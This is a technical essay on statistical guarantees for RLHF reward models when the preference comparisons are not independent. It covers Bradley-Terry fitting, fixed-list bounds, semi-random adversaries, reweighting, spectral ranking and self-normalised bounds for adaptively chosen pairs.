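# Reward-model guarantees when the compared responses are not independent samples

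## What a reward model learns from, and where independence is assumed

A reward model is a function, nearly always a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to track how good a judge would find the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model to produce responses with high reward. The reward model replaces the judge during this training, so its errors affect the finished language model. A sizeable body of statistical research aims to bound those errors.

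Much of that literature assumes that the comparisons are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. Real comparisons are often collected differently. An algorithm may pick the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain, the responses may come from a model that is changing, or someone with an interest in the result may add their own pairs. How much of a theorem still holds depends on which part of the i.i.d. assumption has failed.

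### From comparisons to rewards

Each item of training data begins with a prompt $x$. One or more language models generate responses to it, and the responses that a judge compares form the candidate set, which contains at least two responses. The judge may be a person or another model, and the judge's answer is the label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a typical arrangement in which a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 training prompts.

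Turning labels into numbers requires an assumption about how judges choose. Under the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is an unknown reward function and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Suppose $a$ has reward 1 and $b$ has reward 0. Then $a$ wins with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%. The other 27% of labels are noise around the same two rewards. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%.

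Developers fit $r$ by maximum likelihood: they look for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. For $n$ comparisons with winners $w_i$ and losers $l_i$, that means minimising

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,w_i) - r(x_i,l_i)\big).$$

In the example above, a comparison that $a$ wins adds 0.31 to the sum and one that $b$ wins adds 1.31. If 100 judges compare the two responses and 73 choose $a$, the loss is smallest at a gap of $\log(73/27)$, about 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the procedure amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common architecture as a language model with one added linear layer, which maps the model's internal state at the last token to a single number. Developers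 usually make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so rewards of 101 and 100 fit the labels exactly as well as 1 and 0. The fit also stays the same if we add 100 to every reward on one prompt and subtract 5 from every reward on another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward function leaves every preference probability unchanged. If a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, we therefore can't tell from the scores which response is better. The InstructGPT team shifted its rewards so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but a single shift fixes one constant for the whole model, not one per prompt. Guarantees about reward models therefore concern differences between rewards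 for responses to the same prompt.

For candidate sets larger than two, the Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea. The judge picks response $k$ out of $K$ as the best with probability

$$\frac{\exp r(x,a_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp r(x,a_j)},$$

and a full ranking repeats this choice on whatever responses remain. With rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best response comes first with probability 0.665, the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.731, and the correct order as a whole has probability 0.486. At $K=2$ the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. Many developers do not use the ranking likelihood at all and split each ranking into its pairs, which gives 6 comparisons from four responses and 36 from nine. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, find that both routes converge when the true reward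 is linear, though the ranking likelihood eventually makes better use of the data.

### Three assumptions inside "i.i.d."

Authors tend to state independence as a single condition on "comparisons". *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) calls it a standard simplification in the Bradley-Terry model that is approximately valid when comparisons come from different people or different times. It cites analyses of sports leagues and several RLHF papers that adopt the assumption with good results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the same condition, which it describes as the absence of annotator effects, among assumptions that are often violated in practice. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a model can predict well even on dependent data, so good results don't establish independence. But neither makes clear which of at least three kinds of independence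 it means.

Independence across candidate sets means that one prompt with its responses carries no information about the next. It fails if the same prompt recurs, if similar prompts arrive together, or if earlier labels influence which pair is chosen next. The InstructGPT data contained up to 200 prompts from a single user. The team put each user's prompts in only one of the training, validation and test splits. This prevents the model from being evaluated on users whose prompts it was trained on, but it does not make the training prompts independent of one another.

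Independence within a candidate set means that, given the prompt, the two responses are separate draws. This holds in the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, where one fine-tuned model answers each prompt twice. Theorems often don't require it. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, allow any joint distribution of the two responses given the prompt, so the second may be a rewrite of the first. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) allows the same for $K$ responses.

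A similar-sounding condition is that the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study data of this kind in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* It arises, for example, if a "good" generator writes all the winners and a "bad" one all the losers. Independent responses do not in general produce independent winners and losers. If a fair coin again decides whether each member of the pair is the response with reward 1 or the one with reward 0, and ties are broken at random, the better response beats the worse one in 36.6% of comparisons. Independence of winner and loser would require 37.9%. The difference is small here, but neither condition can replace the other in a proof.

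The last assumption is that, given the prompt and the pair of responses, each label is drawn with the Bradley-Terry probability, independently of everything that came before. Annotator effects break this assumption, because a judge who prefers long answers biases every label they give. Splitting a ranking into pairs also breaks it. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, an independent label would favour the best over the worst 88% of the time. But if a judge has already ranked the best above the middle and the middle above the worst, the third label is certain to favour the best.

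The InstructGPT team found that comparisons were "very correlated within each labeling task", and that a reward model overfitted in one pass when they shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset. Keeping the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step prevented this. The paper's explanation is that shuffling uses each response in as many as $K-1$ separate gradient updates. The result therefore shows that reusing responses across updates can cause overfitting, but it measures the statistical effect of dependent labels only indirectly.

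Theorems for data gathered in sequence often replace full independence with a weaker condition, predictable choice. The pair in round $t$ may depend on every earlier prompt, pair and label, and on any extra randomness, but not on the label it is about to receive. Writing $y_t = 1$ if $a_t$ wins, and adding fresh label noise, one has

$$P(y_t = 1 \mid \text{history}, x_t, a_t, b_t) = \sigma\big(r(x_t,a_t) - r(x_t,b_t)\big).$$

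Under this condition the maximum-likelihood loss keeps its form. The probability of the whole record is a product with two factors per round: the probability that this pair came up given the history, and the probability of the label given the pair. The reward function appears only in the label factor, so the other factor doesn't affect which reward function minimises the loss. But it no longer follows automatically that the minimiser lies near the true reward function.

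Filtering by label violates predictable choice, even with honest judges and randomly drawn pairs. Suppose a developer asks two judges about every pair and keeps only the comparisons on which they agree. At a true reward gap of 1, both judges choose the better response with probability 0.534 and both choose the worse one with probability 0.072. The better response therefore wins 88% of the remaining comparisons, as it would without filtering at a gap of 2. In general, if a single judge favours $a$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, $a$ wins with probability $\sigma(2\Delta)$ in the filtered data. Maximum likelihood still recovers the order of the responses, but its estimated reward differences converge to twice the true ones.

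### How a candidate set can arise

Methods of forming candidate sets can be roughly ordered by how much of this structure they preserve. At one end, responses are drawn independently from a base distribution supplied by a fixed model, with new responses for each prompt. The base distribution then determines the comparison distribution, which is how often the judge sees each pair, regardless of which response wins. Pairs that never come up don't affect the loss, so the comparison distribution determines which reward differences the data can reveal. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

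With a fixed list, someone writes down all the pairs before judging starts, and only the labels are random. There is no distribution from which to draw a "new pair" unless the analyst supplies one.

A semi-random adversary can add comparisons to a random set or raise the probability of certain pairs, but cannot remove any comparisons. Even if the added labels are honest, the additions change the comparison distribution and therefore each pair's weight in the loss.

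When candidate sets are chosen using earlier labels, they are no longer independent of each other. An active-learning algorithm, for example, sends the judge the pairs on which its current estimates are least certain. As long as each choice is predictable, meaning that it is determined by data observed before the new label, the noise in that label still can't be predicted from the earlier data.

Responses sampled from the model in training are formally also a case of predictable choice, because the model generates them before the judge sees them. They differ from other cases because training changes both the base distribution and the responses on which the reward model needs to be right. InstructGPT's developers took most of their comparisons from models fine-tuned on demonstrations and some from models they had already optimised against a reward model.

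Selection within a set can also remove the fresh label. In best-of-$N$ selection, a developer generates $N$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. That response may then enter the data as the winner over a random response or the worst one, so the same score determines both the pair and the winner. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) includes both designs.

In the most general setting, both the pairs and the labels are arbitrary. There may be no true reward function, and label noise may not average out. We can still compare the learner's prediction errors with those of a benchmark, such as the single reward function that would have predicted the labels best in hindsight.

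### Four kinds of guarantee

Theorems about reward models differ in what they bound as much as in what they assume.

- A guarantee on the pairs compared limits the gap between estimated and true reward differences, summed over the training pairs themselves, as in the analysis of maximum likelihood in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025).
- A guarantee on new pairs limits the expected error on a further comparison from a stated comparison distribution.
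- A regret guarantee limits the learner's cumulative loss over a sequence minus that of a stated benchmark, where the loss comes either from predicting labels (prediction regret) or from the true reward of the responses chosen (decision regret).
- A guarantee on the trained policy, the language model seen as a rule for choosing responses, limits how much true reward that policy gives up against the best alternative.

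Zhu and colleagues show that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward estimate can fail even when that estimate converges.

The classical i.i.d. bound is a guarantee on new pairs, and it is the natural point of comparison for everything weaker. Treat each reward function as a classifier that names the higher-scoring response as the winner. Let $\mathrm{err}_S(r)$ be its share of wrong calls on $n$ training comparisons and $\mathrm{err}_D(r)$ its error probability on a new comparison from the same distribution. For a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, the theorem in Zhao's monograph gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$ at once,

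$$|\mathrm{err}_D(r) - \mathrm{err}_S(r)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{R}|) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof starts with one reward function chosen before the data arrive. Whether that function misjudges each comparison is then an independent coin flip, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its average error differs from the mean by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Because the function is actually chosen during training, using the data, the proof then adds up this failure probability over all of $\mathcal{R}$, which introduces the $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ term. With a million candidate functions, about 3,800 comparisons are enough to estimate every function's error rate to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. Squaring the number of functions raises that to about 6,600. Real networks have infinitely many possible settings. Some versions of the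 proof handle this by counting label patterns instead of functions, but Zhao notes that their bounds are often vacuous for networks with more parameters than data.

The bound needs neither the Bradley-Terry model nor independent responses within a pair, because only whole comparisons, each with its label, have to be i.i.d. Splitting 33,000 rankings of nine responses each would yield almost 1.2 million pairs, but pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so setting $n$ to that number would make the bound six times tighter than the data justify. A safe analysis first averages the errors within each prompt, then sets $n$ to 33,000.

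The "identically distributed" part of "i.i.d." is a separate assumption from independence. Under it, $\mathrm{err}_D$ measures the error on new comparisons from the same distribution as the training comparisons. The bound covers only such comparisons, but a policy trained on the reward model produces its own responses. The harder developers optimise the policy, the more of its responses fall where labels are scarce, and the reward model's error there can be large even when $\mathrm{err}_D$ is small.

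## Guarantees when the pairs are fixed in advance or added by an adversary

The classical bound doesn't apply to a fixed list of pairs, because the pairs weren't drawn from a distribution. Maximum likelihood can still estimate the reward differences, because it only needs the labels to be random. Given the list, the labels must be independent draws from the Bradley-Terry model. The list may contain duplicates, cover some topics far more heavily than others, or come from someone with an interest in the outcome.

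### The bound for a fixed list

Zhu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear rewards. They describe each prompt and response by a vector $\phi(x,a)$ of $d$ known features and assume that the true reward is $\langle\theta^\star,\phi(x,a)\rangle$ for some unknown $\theta^\star$. In a language model, the features would be the internal state just before the last layer, and training would adjust only that last layer. For comparison $i$, let $z_i=\phi(x_i,a_i)-\phi(x_i,b_i)$ be the feature difference between the two responses. The design matrix of $n$ comparisons is

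$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top .$$

For any $\lambda>0$, the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$, $B$ is an upper bound on the length of $\theta^\star$, $\gamma$ is the curvature constant, and $C$ is a universal constant whose value the paper does not give. The terms with $\lambda$ account for directions in feature space along which the responses in every training pair are identical. In those directions, the inequality bounds the error only by a multiple of $B$, which adds nothing to the assumptions.

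With $\lambda=0$, the square of the norm on the left is the squared error in the estimated reward difference, averaged over the $n$ training pairs. The theorem is therefore a guarantee about those pairs.

The proof first bounds the curvature of the loss from below. The second derivative is the average of $\sigma'(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\,z_iz_i^\top$, and every slope $\sigma'$ is at least $\gamma$. Moving from $\theta^\star$ to $\theta^\star+\Delta$ therefore increases the loss by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ plus a linear term from the gradient at $\theta^\star$.

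That gradient is

$$g=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-p_i)\,z_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the true probability that $a_i$ wins. Each $y_i-p_i$ has mean zero whichever pair it belongs to, so the terms tend to cancel. A yes-or-no label has variance at most 1/4, which makes the expected value of $\|g\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ at most $d/4n$. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms turns this average into a statement that holds with high probability.

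Since $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, its loss can't exceed the loss at $\theta^\star$. The linear term must therefore offset the rise due to curvature, which requires $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\le\|g\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ and substituting the size of the gradient gives a root-mean-square error of at most $\tfrac1\gamma\sqrt{d/n}$.

This argument does not require the pairs to be drawn at random. The list of pairs matters only through $\Sigma$, which does not depend on the labels. If earlier labels influenced the choice of later pairs, $\Sigma$ would depend on the noise and the concentration step would fail.

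For a last layer with 4,096 features and rewards that never differ by more than 2, $\gamma$ is 0.105, and the simplified bound requires about 37 million comparisons to bring the root-mean-square error down to 0.1. Practical datasets are far smaller. Part of the discrepancy may come from setting $d$ to the full number of features. The proof also works when $d$ is the number of dimensions that the feature differences span, and Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. With 50 dimensions, the bound requires about 450,000 comparisons.

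The same framework covers rankings: if a developer splits each ranking of $K$ responses into pairs, the bound keeps its form, but $n$ is the number of rankings rather than pairs. For the full ranking likelihood, the paper's bound has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root (6,561 for nine responses), which the paper describes as probably an artefact of the analysis.

The guarantee is much weaker for neural networks than for linear rewards. For a smooth nonlinear reward function, Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar inequality with an added term that depends on $\alpha_2$, a limit on the second derivative of the reward with respect to the network's parameters. This term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, and the paper lists finding a bound that vanishes in this case as an open problem. With a reward range of 5, $B=1$ and $\alpha_2$ as small as 0.001, the term contributes about 0.39 before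 multiplication by $C$. The theorem therefore covers a reward model whose lower layers stay frozen but gives little guarantee for one trained end to end.

### The price of a wide reward range

The curvature constant measures how strongly win rates respond to rewards where they respond least. If rewards for the same prompt differ by at most $R$, then

$$\gamma=\sigma'(R)=\frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}} .$$

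The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 when two responses are equally good and falls quickly as the gap in their rewards grows. At a gap of 2, the worse response wins one comparison in eight. At a gap of 5 it wins one in 149, at 9 one in 8,100, and at 10 about one in 22,000. Distinguishing a gap of 9 from a gap of 10 therefore takes tens of thousands of comparisons of the same pair.

| Largest reward difference $R$ | Curvature constant $\gamma$ | Data needed under the bound, relative to $R=2$ | Data needed in large samples, relative to $R=2$ |
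|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 250 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 5.3 million | 2,300 |

The third column follows from the theorem's $1/\gamma^2$ factor, which overstates the problem. The proof combines the largest possible label noise, a variance of 1/4, with the smallest possible curvature, but the two can't occur on the same pair. The variance of a Bradley-Terry label is $p(1-p)$, which is also the slope of the sigmoid at that pair's reward gap, so pairs with little curvature also have little noise. Large-sample theory uses the same slope for both and gives a mean squared error of at most $d/(\gamma n)$, which is the basis for the last column. The error bound there still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent.

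Zhu and colleagues' lemma also gives $\gamma$ with too small an exponent. It uses half the range in the exponent, but their proof derives the full range, and the table follows the proof. At $R=10$, the two versions differ by a factor of 146 in $\gamma$ and about 21,000 in the amount of data required.

### Errors that an average over training pairs can hide

A reward model can have a small average error on the training pairs but a large error on a pair that nobody compared. The clearest case is a fixed set of responses to one prompt, where each response's reward is a separate free parameter. The comparison graph for this set has a node for each response and an edge for each comparison.

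In this case $n\Sigma$ is the graph's Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons involving a response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between two responses. Zhu and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues analysed this problem in 2015, and that their own proof follows the same structure with general features in place of separate responses. The Laplacian always has one eigenvalue of zero, because adding a constant to all rewards changes no label. If the graph has two unconnected parts, a second eigenvalue is also zero. All the rewards in one part can then shift by a constant relative to the other's without affecting the loss, and no number of further labels within the parts can determine the difference.

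Connected graphs still vary in how precisely they determine a given reward difference. We can treat each comparison as an electrical resistor whose resistance is one over the slope of the sigmoid at the true reward gap. In large samples, the variance of the estimated reward difference between two responses is then the effective resistance between them.

Suppose five equally good responses form a chain, with 100 comparisons on each of the four links. Equal responses have a slope of 1/4, so one comparison has resistance 4. The 100 comparisons on a link are in parallel, so the link has resistance 0.04. The four links are in series, so the total resistance is 0.16, and the estimated difference between the two end responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16}=0.4$. If the developer had used all 400 comparisons to compare the two end responses directly, the resistance would have been 0.01 and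 the standard error 0.1. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 through the chain would take 6,400 comparisons.

The design norm reflects only part of this. On the chain, the root-mean-square error over the training pairs is 0.2, because each link has a variance of 0.04. To get from there to a pair with feature difference $z$, one can use

$$|\langle \hat\theta-\theta^\star,z\rangle|\le \|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma .$$

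The first factor on the right measures connectivity. It equals 4 for the two ends of the chain and 1 for the direct design. The inequality gives 0.8 for the chain, twice the true standard error, a looseness typical of worst-case bounds. The same formula applies to language-model features, where pairs from different prompts can improve each other's estimates if their feature differences point in similar directions. A policy that seeks the highest estimated reward may well choose a poorly connected response.

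Suppose someone adds 100,000 honest comparisons to the first link of the chain. The resistance of that link falls almost to zero, and the standard error between the ends falls from 0.4 to 0.35. The average error over the training pairs falls from 0.2 to 0.013, because nearly all the training pairs are now copies of the pair in that link. Both figures are correct, but a developer who looked only at the average error would believe that the reward model had become about fifteen times more accurate.

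### Why extra honest comparisons cause trouble

In the semi-random model of *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a random graph on $m$ items includes each pair independently with probability $p$. An adversary looks at this graph and adds any pairs they like. Judges then give $s$ independent, honest labels to every pair in the enlarged graph. The statistician wants to identify the $K$ items with the highest rewards, but doesn't know which pairs were in the random graph.

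By Rayleigh's monotonicity law, a new resistor never raises the resistance between two points of a network, so in large samples extra honest labels from the adversary never make a maximum-likelihood estimate less precise. The adversary can still cause problems for finite-sample guarantees, which have to control the error on every item at once. A bound on the average error is not enough. If the squared errors of 1,000 items add up to 1, each item may be off by about 0.03, or a single item may be off by 1 and wrongly enter the top group.

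The standard proof of such item-by-item control for uniformly random graphs is the leave-one-out argument. To study item $i$, the analyst constructs a second estimate that doesn't use the random outcomes of $i$'s own comparisons. Because the second estimate is independent of those outcomes, their noise averages out and the two estimates are close. The argument relies on independent edges and on every item having roughly the same number of partners. An adversary who has seen the graph can violate both conditions. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier leave-one-out analysis for arbitrary graphs, when applied to a uniformly random one, needs $1/p$ times as many comparisons as the best possible method, or a hundred times as many if $p$ is 1%.

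The second difficulty concerns the spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which is small when the graph has a bottleneck, such as two large groups with few comparisons between them. Extra comparisons can't lower this eigenvalue, but they can lower its ratio to the largest degree (the highest number of comparisons involving any one item), and proofs depend on that ratio too. In the chain above, the 100,000 additional comparisons raise the eigenvalue from 38 to 43 but lower the ratio from 0.19 to 0.0004.

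This ratio strongly affects the sample sizes a theorem requires. In the general bound of Yang and colleagues, the required number of labels per pair grows with the fourth power of the largest degree and falls with the fifth power of the eigenvalue. Suppose the largest degree among 1,000 items is 100, and an adversary adds comparisons between one item and all the others. The fourth power of the largest degree rises by a factor of about 10,000, while the eigenvalue hardly changes.

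### Reweighting the comparison graph

Their remedy is to give each compared pair a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 in the likelihood, so that the weighted graph again resembles a uniformly random one. The weights solve an optimisation problem:

$$\max_w\ \lambda_2(L_w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w_{ij}\le 1,\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}\le 2mp\ \text{ for every item } i,$$

where $L_w$ is the weighted Laplacian and $\lambda_2$ its second-smallest eigenvalue. The second constraint caps the total weight on any item at about twice its expected number of partners in the random graph. The cap contains $p$, so the developer has to know or estimate the base probability.

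The statistician does not need to identify the comparisons the adversary added. One permitted solution gives weight 1 to all original pairs and weight 0 to all added ones, and with high probability its eigenvalue is at least $mp/2$. The best solution's eigenvalue is at least as large, even if that solution keeps many of the adversary's pairs. Yang and colleagues approximately solve the problem, which is a semidefinite programme (a type of convex optimisation over matrices), in rounds. Each round identifies the directions in which the current weighted graph is weakest and puts weight on the pairs that would strengthen them, within the caps. The final weights are the average over all rounds. The running time is nearly proportional to the number of compared pairs.

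The paper proves that the weighted estimate is accurate by following an imaginary gradient descent from the true rewards to the weighted estimate, instead of using a leave-one-out argument. Label noise shifts each reward difference by an amount proportional to the square root of its effective resistance, and the curvature of the loss adds a smaller second-order term. As long as this term stays small, every difference stays within a narrow band around its true value throughout the descent.

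Suppose $mp$ is at least a constant times $\log m$ and $mps$ at least a constant times $\kappa^4\log^3 m$, where $\kappa=e^R$ and $R$ is the range of the true rewards. Then, with probability at least $1-m^{-10}$, the largest error on any item is at most

$$C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{mps}} .$$

The weighted estimate identifies the top $K$ items exactly once $m^2ps$, roughly the number of labels on the random part of the graph, exceeds a constant times $\kappa^2 m\log m/\Delta_K^2$. $\Delta_K$ is the reward gap between the items ranked $K$ and $K+1$.

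Even without an adversary, every method fails with substantial probability if the number of labels is below a small constant times $m\log m/\Delta_K^2$. This lower bound matches the theorem for small gaps. For gaps larger than about $1/\log m$, the condition on $mps$ determines how many labels the weighted method needs, which is about $m\log^3 m$. With 1,000 items and all constants left out, a gap of 0.1 requires 690,000 labels under both results. A gap of 1 requires 6,900 under the lower bound and 330,000 under the theorem, a ratio of $\log^2 m\approx 48$. Yang and colleagues don't expect this difference to be fundamental.

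The constants are a bigger concern than the logarithms. The paper treats $\kappa$ as fixed, but $\kappa^4$ is about 3,000 for a reward range of 2 and 485 million for a range of 5. Because each item has its own free reward, with no shared features, the theorem fits a large pool of responses to one prompt, or a leaderboard of language models, better than a reward model trained on thousands of prompts with a few responses each.

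It is an open question whether maximum likelihood needs the weights. On a chain they make no difference, because each link's estimate depends only on the labels for that link. Yang and colleagues also analyse items in clusters, where judges compare pairs within a cluster more often than pairs across clusters. Their general bound is poor for such graphs, but a separate proof shows that the unweighted estimate achieves essentially the same error rate as the weighted one, under slightly different conditions on the sample size.

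The simulation also leaves open whether weighting helps. It uses 200 items and an adversary who adds every missing pair within two groups of about 67 items each. Weighted maximum likelihood on the enlarged graph is compared with plain maximum likelihood on the random part alone, but not with plain maximum likelihood on the enlarged graph, which is what a developer without a weighting scheme would use. So the current case for weights under honest Bradley-Terry labels is that they make a strong proof possible. If no reward function fits the labels, weights also matter because they change which reward function the fit approaches.

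### The same adversary against a spectral method

The spectral method, also known as rank centrality, is a common alternative to maximum likelihood that depends more directly on a spectral gap. It uses a random walk over the items. Each step picks one of the items compared with the current one and moves there with probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the new item won. The long-run share of time spent at each item estimates $e^{r}$ up to a common factor. With two responses of reward 1 and 0, the walk spends 73% of the time at the better one.

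Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, study this method against a weaker adversary. This adversary can raise the probability of including any pair from $p$ to some $q_{ij}\le 1$, but must do so before the graph is generated, and each pair is still included independently. The same uneven sampling can arise without malice. In their example, a team collects comparisons within one set of items and adds more items halfway through, so the old pairs end up overrepresented.

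Without any weights, the method reaches the same error rate as on a uniformly random graph, of order $\sqrt{\log m/(mps)}$ relative to the largest score, under two conditions. The first limits how unevenly an item's comparisons may concentrate on a few partners:

$$m\sum_j q_{ij}^2\le c\Big(\sum_j q_{ij}\Big)^2\quad\text{for every item } i,$$

with a constant $c$ that doesn't grow with $m$. Uniform sampling gives a ratio of about 1. If an item among 1,000 has ten certain partners and a 1% chance of comparison with each of the others, the ratio is about 25. The second condition is that the walk's spectral gap, which determines how quickly the walker forgets where they started, stays above a fixed positive number with high probability.

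Extra comparisons can break only the second condition. The paper gives a small graph whose normalised gap shrinks when one edge is added. Part of the effect arises because the method divides all step probabilities by the largest degree in the graph to make them add up. If 1,000 equally good items have 50 partners each, the walker leaves an item in half of all steps. Once a single item has 999 partners, the walker leaves the others in only 2.5% of steps. The gap shrinks accordingly, although the divisor does not affect the share of time the walker spends on each item in the long run. Bottlenecks between groups of items are more serious, because the walker's long-run balance between the groups then depends on few comparisons.

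Lee and colleagues show that both conditions hold for a family of clustered graphs, provided that pairs within a cluster are at most a constant factor more likely than pairs across clusters and the graph isn't too sparse. For other graphs, they use the weights of Yang and colleagues, which adds a term to the bound. Apart from constants, this term is $\sqrt m/(mp)$ times as large as the main one, so it is no larger than the main term if each item has at least about $\sqrt m$ partners in the random graph. With 10,000 items, that means about 100 partners each. With 18 each, close to the minimum for a connected graph, the additional term would be more than five times the main one. The bound for weighted maximum likelihood has no such term, so its guarantee is currently stronger than the spectral method's on sparse graphs.

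Both spectral theorems also contain very large explicit constants. The unweighted one requires $mp$ to be at least $10{,}240\log m$ even in the most favourable case, so the graph must have at least about 120,000 items. The weighted one requires at least 10,240 labels for every compared pair. The theorems describe how errors scale, but no realistic set of comparisons is nearly large enough for them to formally apply.

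The simulations are informative because they use between 30 and 135 items. In one simulation, the items form three equal blocks. Judges compare all pairs within the first block and between the first and second, no pairs between the first and third, and a small random share of the rest. The unweighted walk's spectral gap decays towards zero as the number of items grows, while weighting keeps it roughly constant. The weighted method has the lower error, and its advantage grows with the number of items. The theorems do not cover this graph, because some pairs have no chance of being compared, so the base probability is zero.

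The other simulation uses a sparse, uniformly random graph. Weighting again enlarges the spectral gap but doesn't reduce the error. A larger gap therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate ranking, and weights seem to help mainly when the sampling is very uneven. Lee and colleagues ran only the spectral method, so their first simulation doesn't show whether plain maximum likelihood would have performed poorly on the same graph.

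### Labels must not influence the graph or the weights

All these results allow unusual pairs, but they require both the pairs and the weights to be chosen without looking at the labels. Yang and colleagues compute their weights from the graph alone, and their central lemma assumes that the weights are independent of the labels. This matters because the gradient involves a sum of terms $w_{ij}(y_{ij}-p_{ij})$, which has mean zero when the weights are independent of the labels but generally not otherwise.

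Suppose two responses are equally good, and two separate sets of comparisons each give an unbiased estimate of their difference with a standard error of 0.1. A developer who gives all the weight to whichever set looks better for response $a$ will find an average advantage of 0.056 for $a$, even though every label is honest. With ten sets to choose from, the average advantage grows to 0.15.

The same restriction applies to the adversary, who may study the random graph and add pairs where they most harm its spectral gap, but must do so before the judges label the pairs. Outside contributors often submit comparisons that already have labels. Suppose someone collects 1,000 honest comparisons and submits only the 600 that favour their preferred responses. They have only added pairs to the dataset, but the graph now depends on the labels, so none of the guarantees above covers the result.

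## Guarantees when each pair is chosen after seeing earlier answers

The theorems for fixed lists don't cover active learning or adversaries who choose difficult candidate sets after seeing past labels. Other theorems cover both, provided every choice is predictable, meaning that it can't depend on the label about to arrive. They still assume that judges answer honestly and that one fixed linear reward function $\langle\theta^\star,\phi(x,a)\rangle$ determines how often each response wins.

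### Why the proof for fixed lists fails

Suppose a developer asks a judge to compare two equally good responses, and asks a second time only if response $a$ loses. Each label is a fair coin toss. Response $a$ wins the first comparison with probability 1/2, which gives it a win share of 100%. It loses and then wins with probability 1/4, for a share of 50%, and loses twice with probability 1/4, for a share of 0%. Its average win share is therefore 62.5%, even though it has a 50% chance of winning each comparison.

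The sum of the label errors $y-\tfrac12$ has no such bias. It ends at 1/2, 0 or −1 in the three cases, and its expected value is zero. No rule for choosing the next comparison can change this, because each new error has mean zero regardless of the earlier answers. Such a sum is a martingale. The bias appears only when we divide by the number of comparisons, which depends on the labels. The proof for fixed lists makes the same kind of division when it measures the gradient relative to the design matrix.

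### The self-normalised bound

A self-normalised bound controls the noise and the design matrix together. Let $z_s$ again be the feature difference of the pair in round $s$, with length at most 1, and let $p_s$ be the true probability that $a_s$ wins. Before round $t$, the accumulated noise and design are

$$S_t=\sum_{s<t}(y_s-p_s)z_s,\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top .$$

For any fixed vector $u$, consider

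$$M_t(u)=\exp\Big(\langle u,S_t\rangle-\tfrac18\sum_{s<t}\langle u,z_s\rangle^2\Big).$$

Each round multiplies $M_t(u)$ by a factor whose mean, given the past and the new pair, is at most 1. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma for yes-or-no outcomes and requires only that the pair is chosen before its label is observed. The expected value of $M_t(u)$ therefore never exceeds its starting value of 1.

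The vector $u$ that best exposes the noise depends on the labels, so we can't simply insert it. Instead, the proof averages $M_t(u)$ over a Gaussian distribution of vectors with covariance $(4/\lambda)I$. The average has a closed form,

$$\Big(\frac{\lambda^d}{\det V_t}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\big(2\|S_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\big),$$

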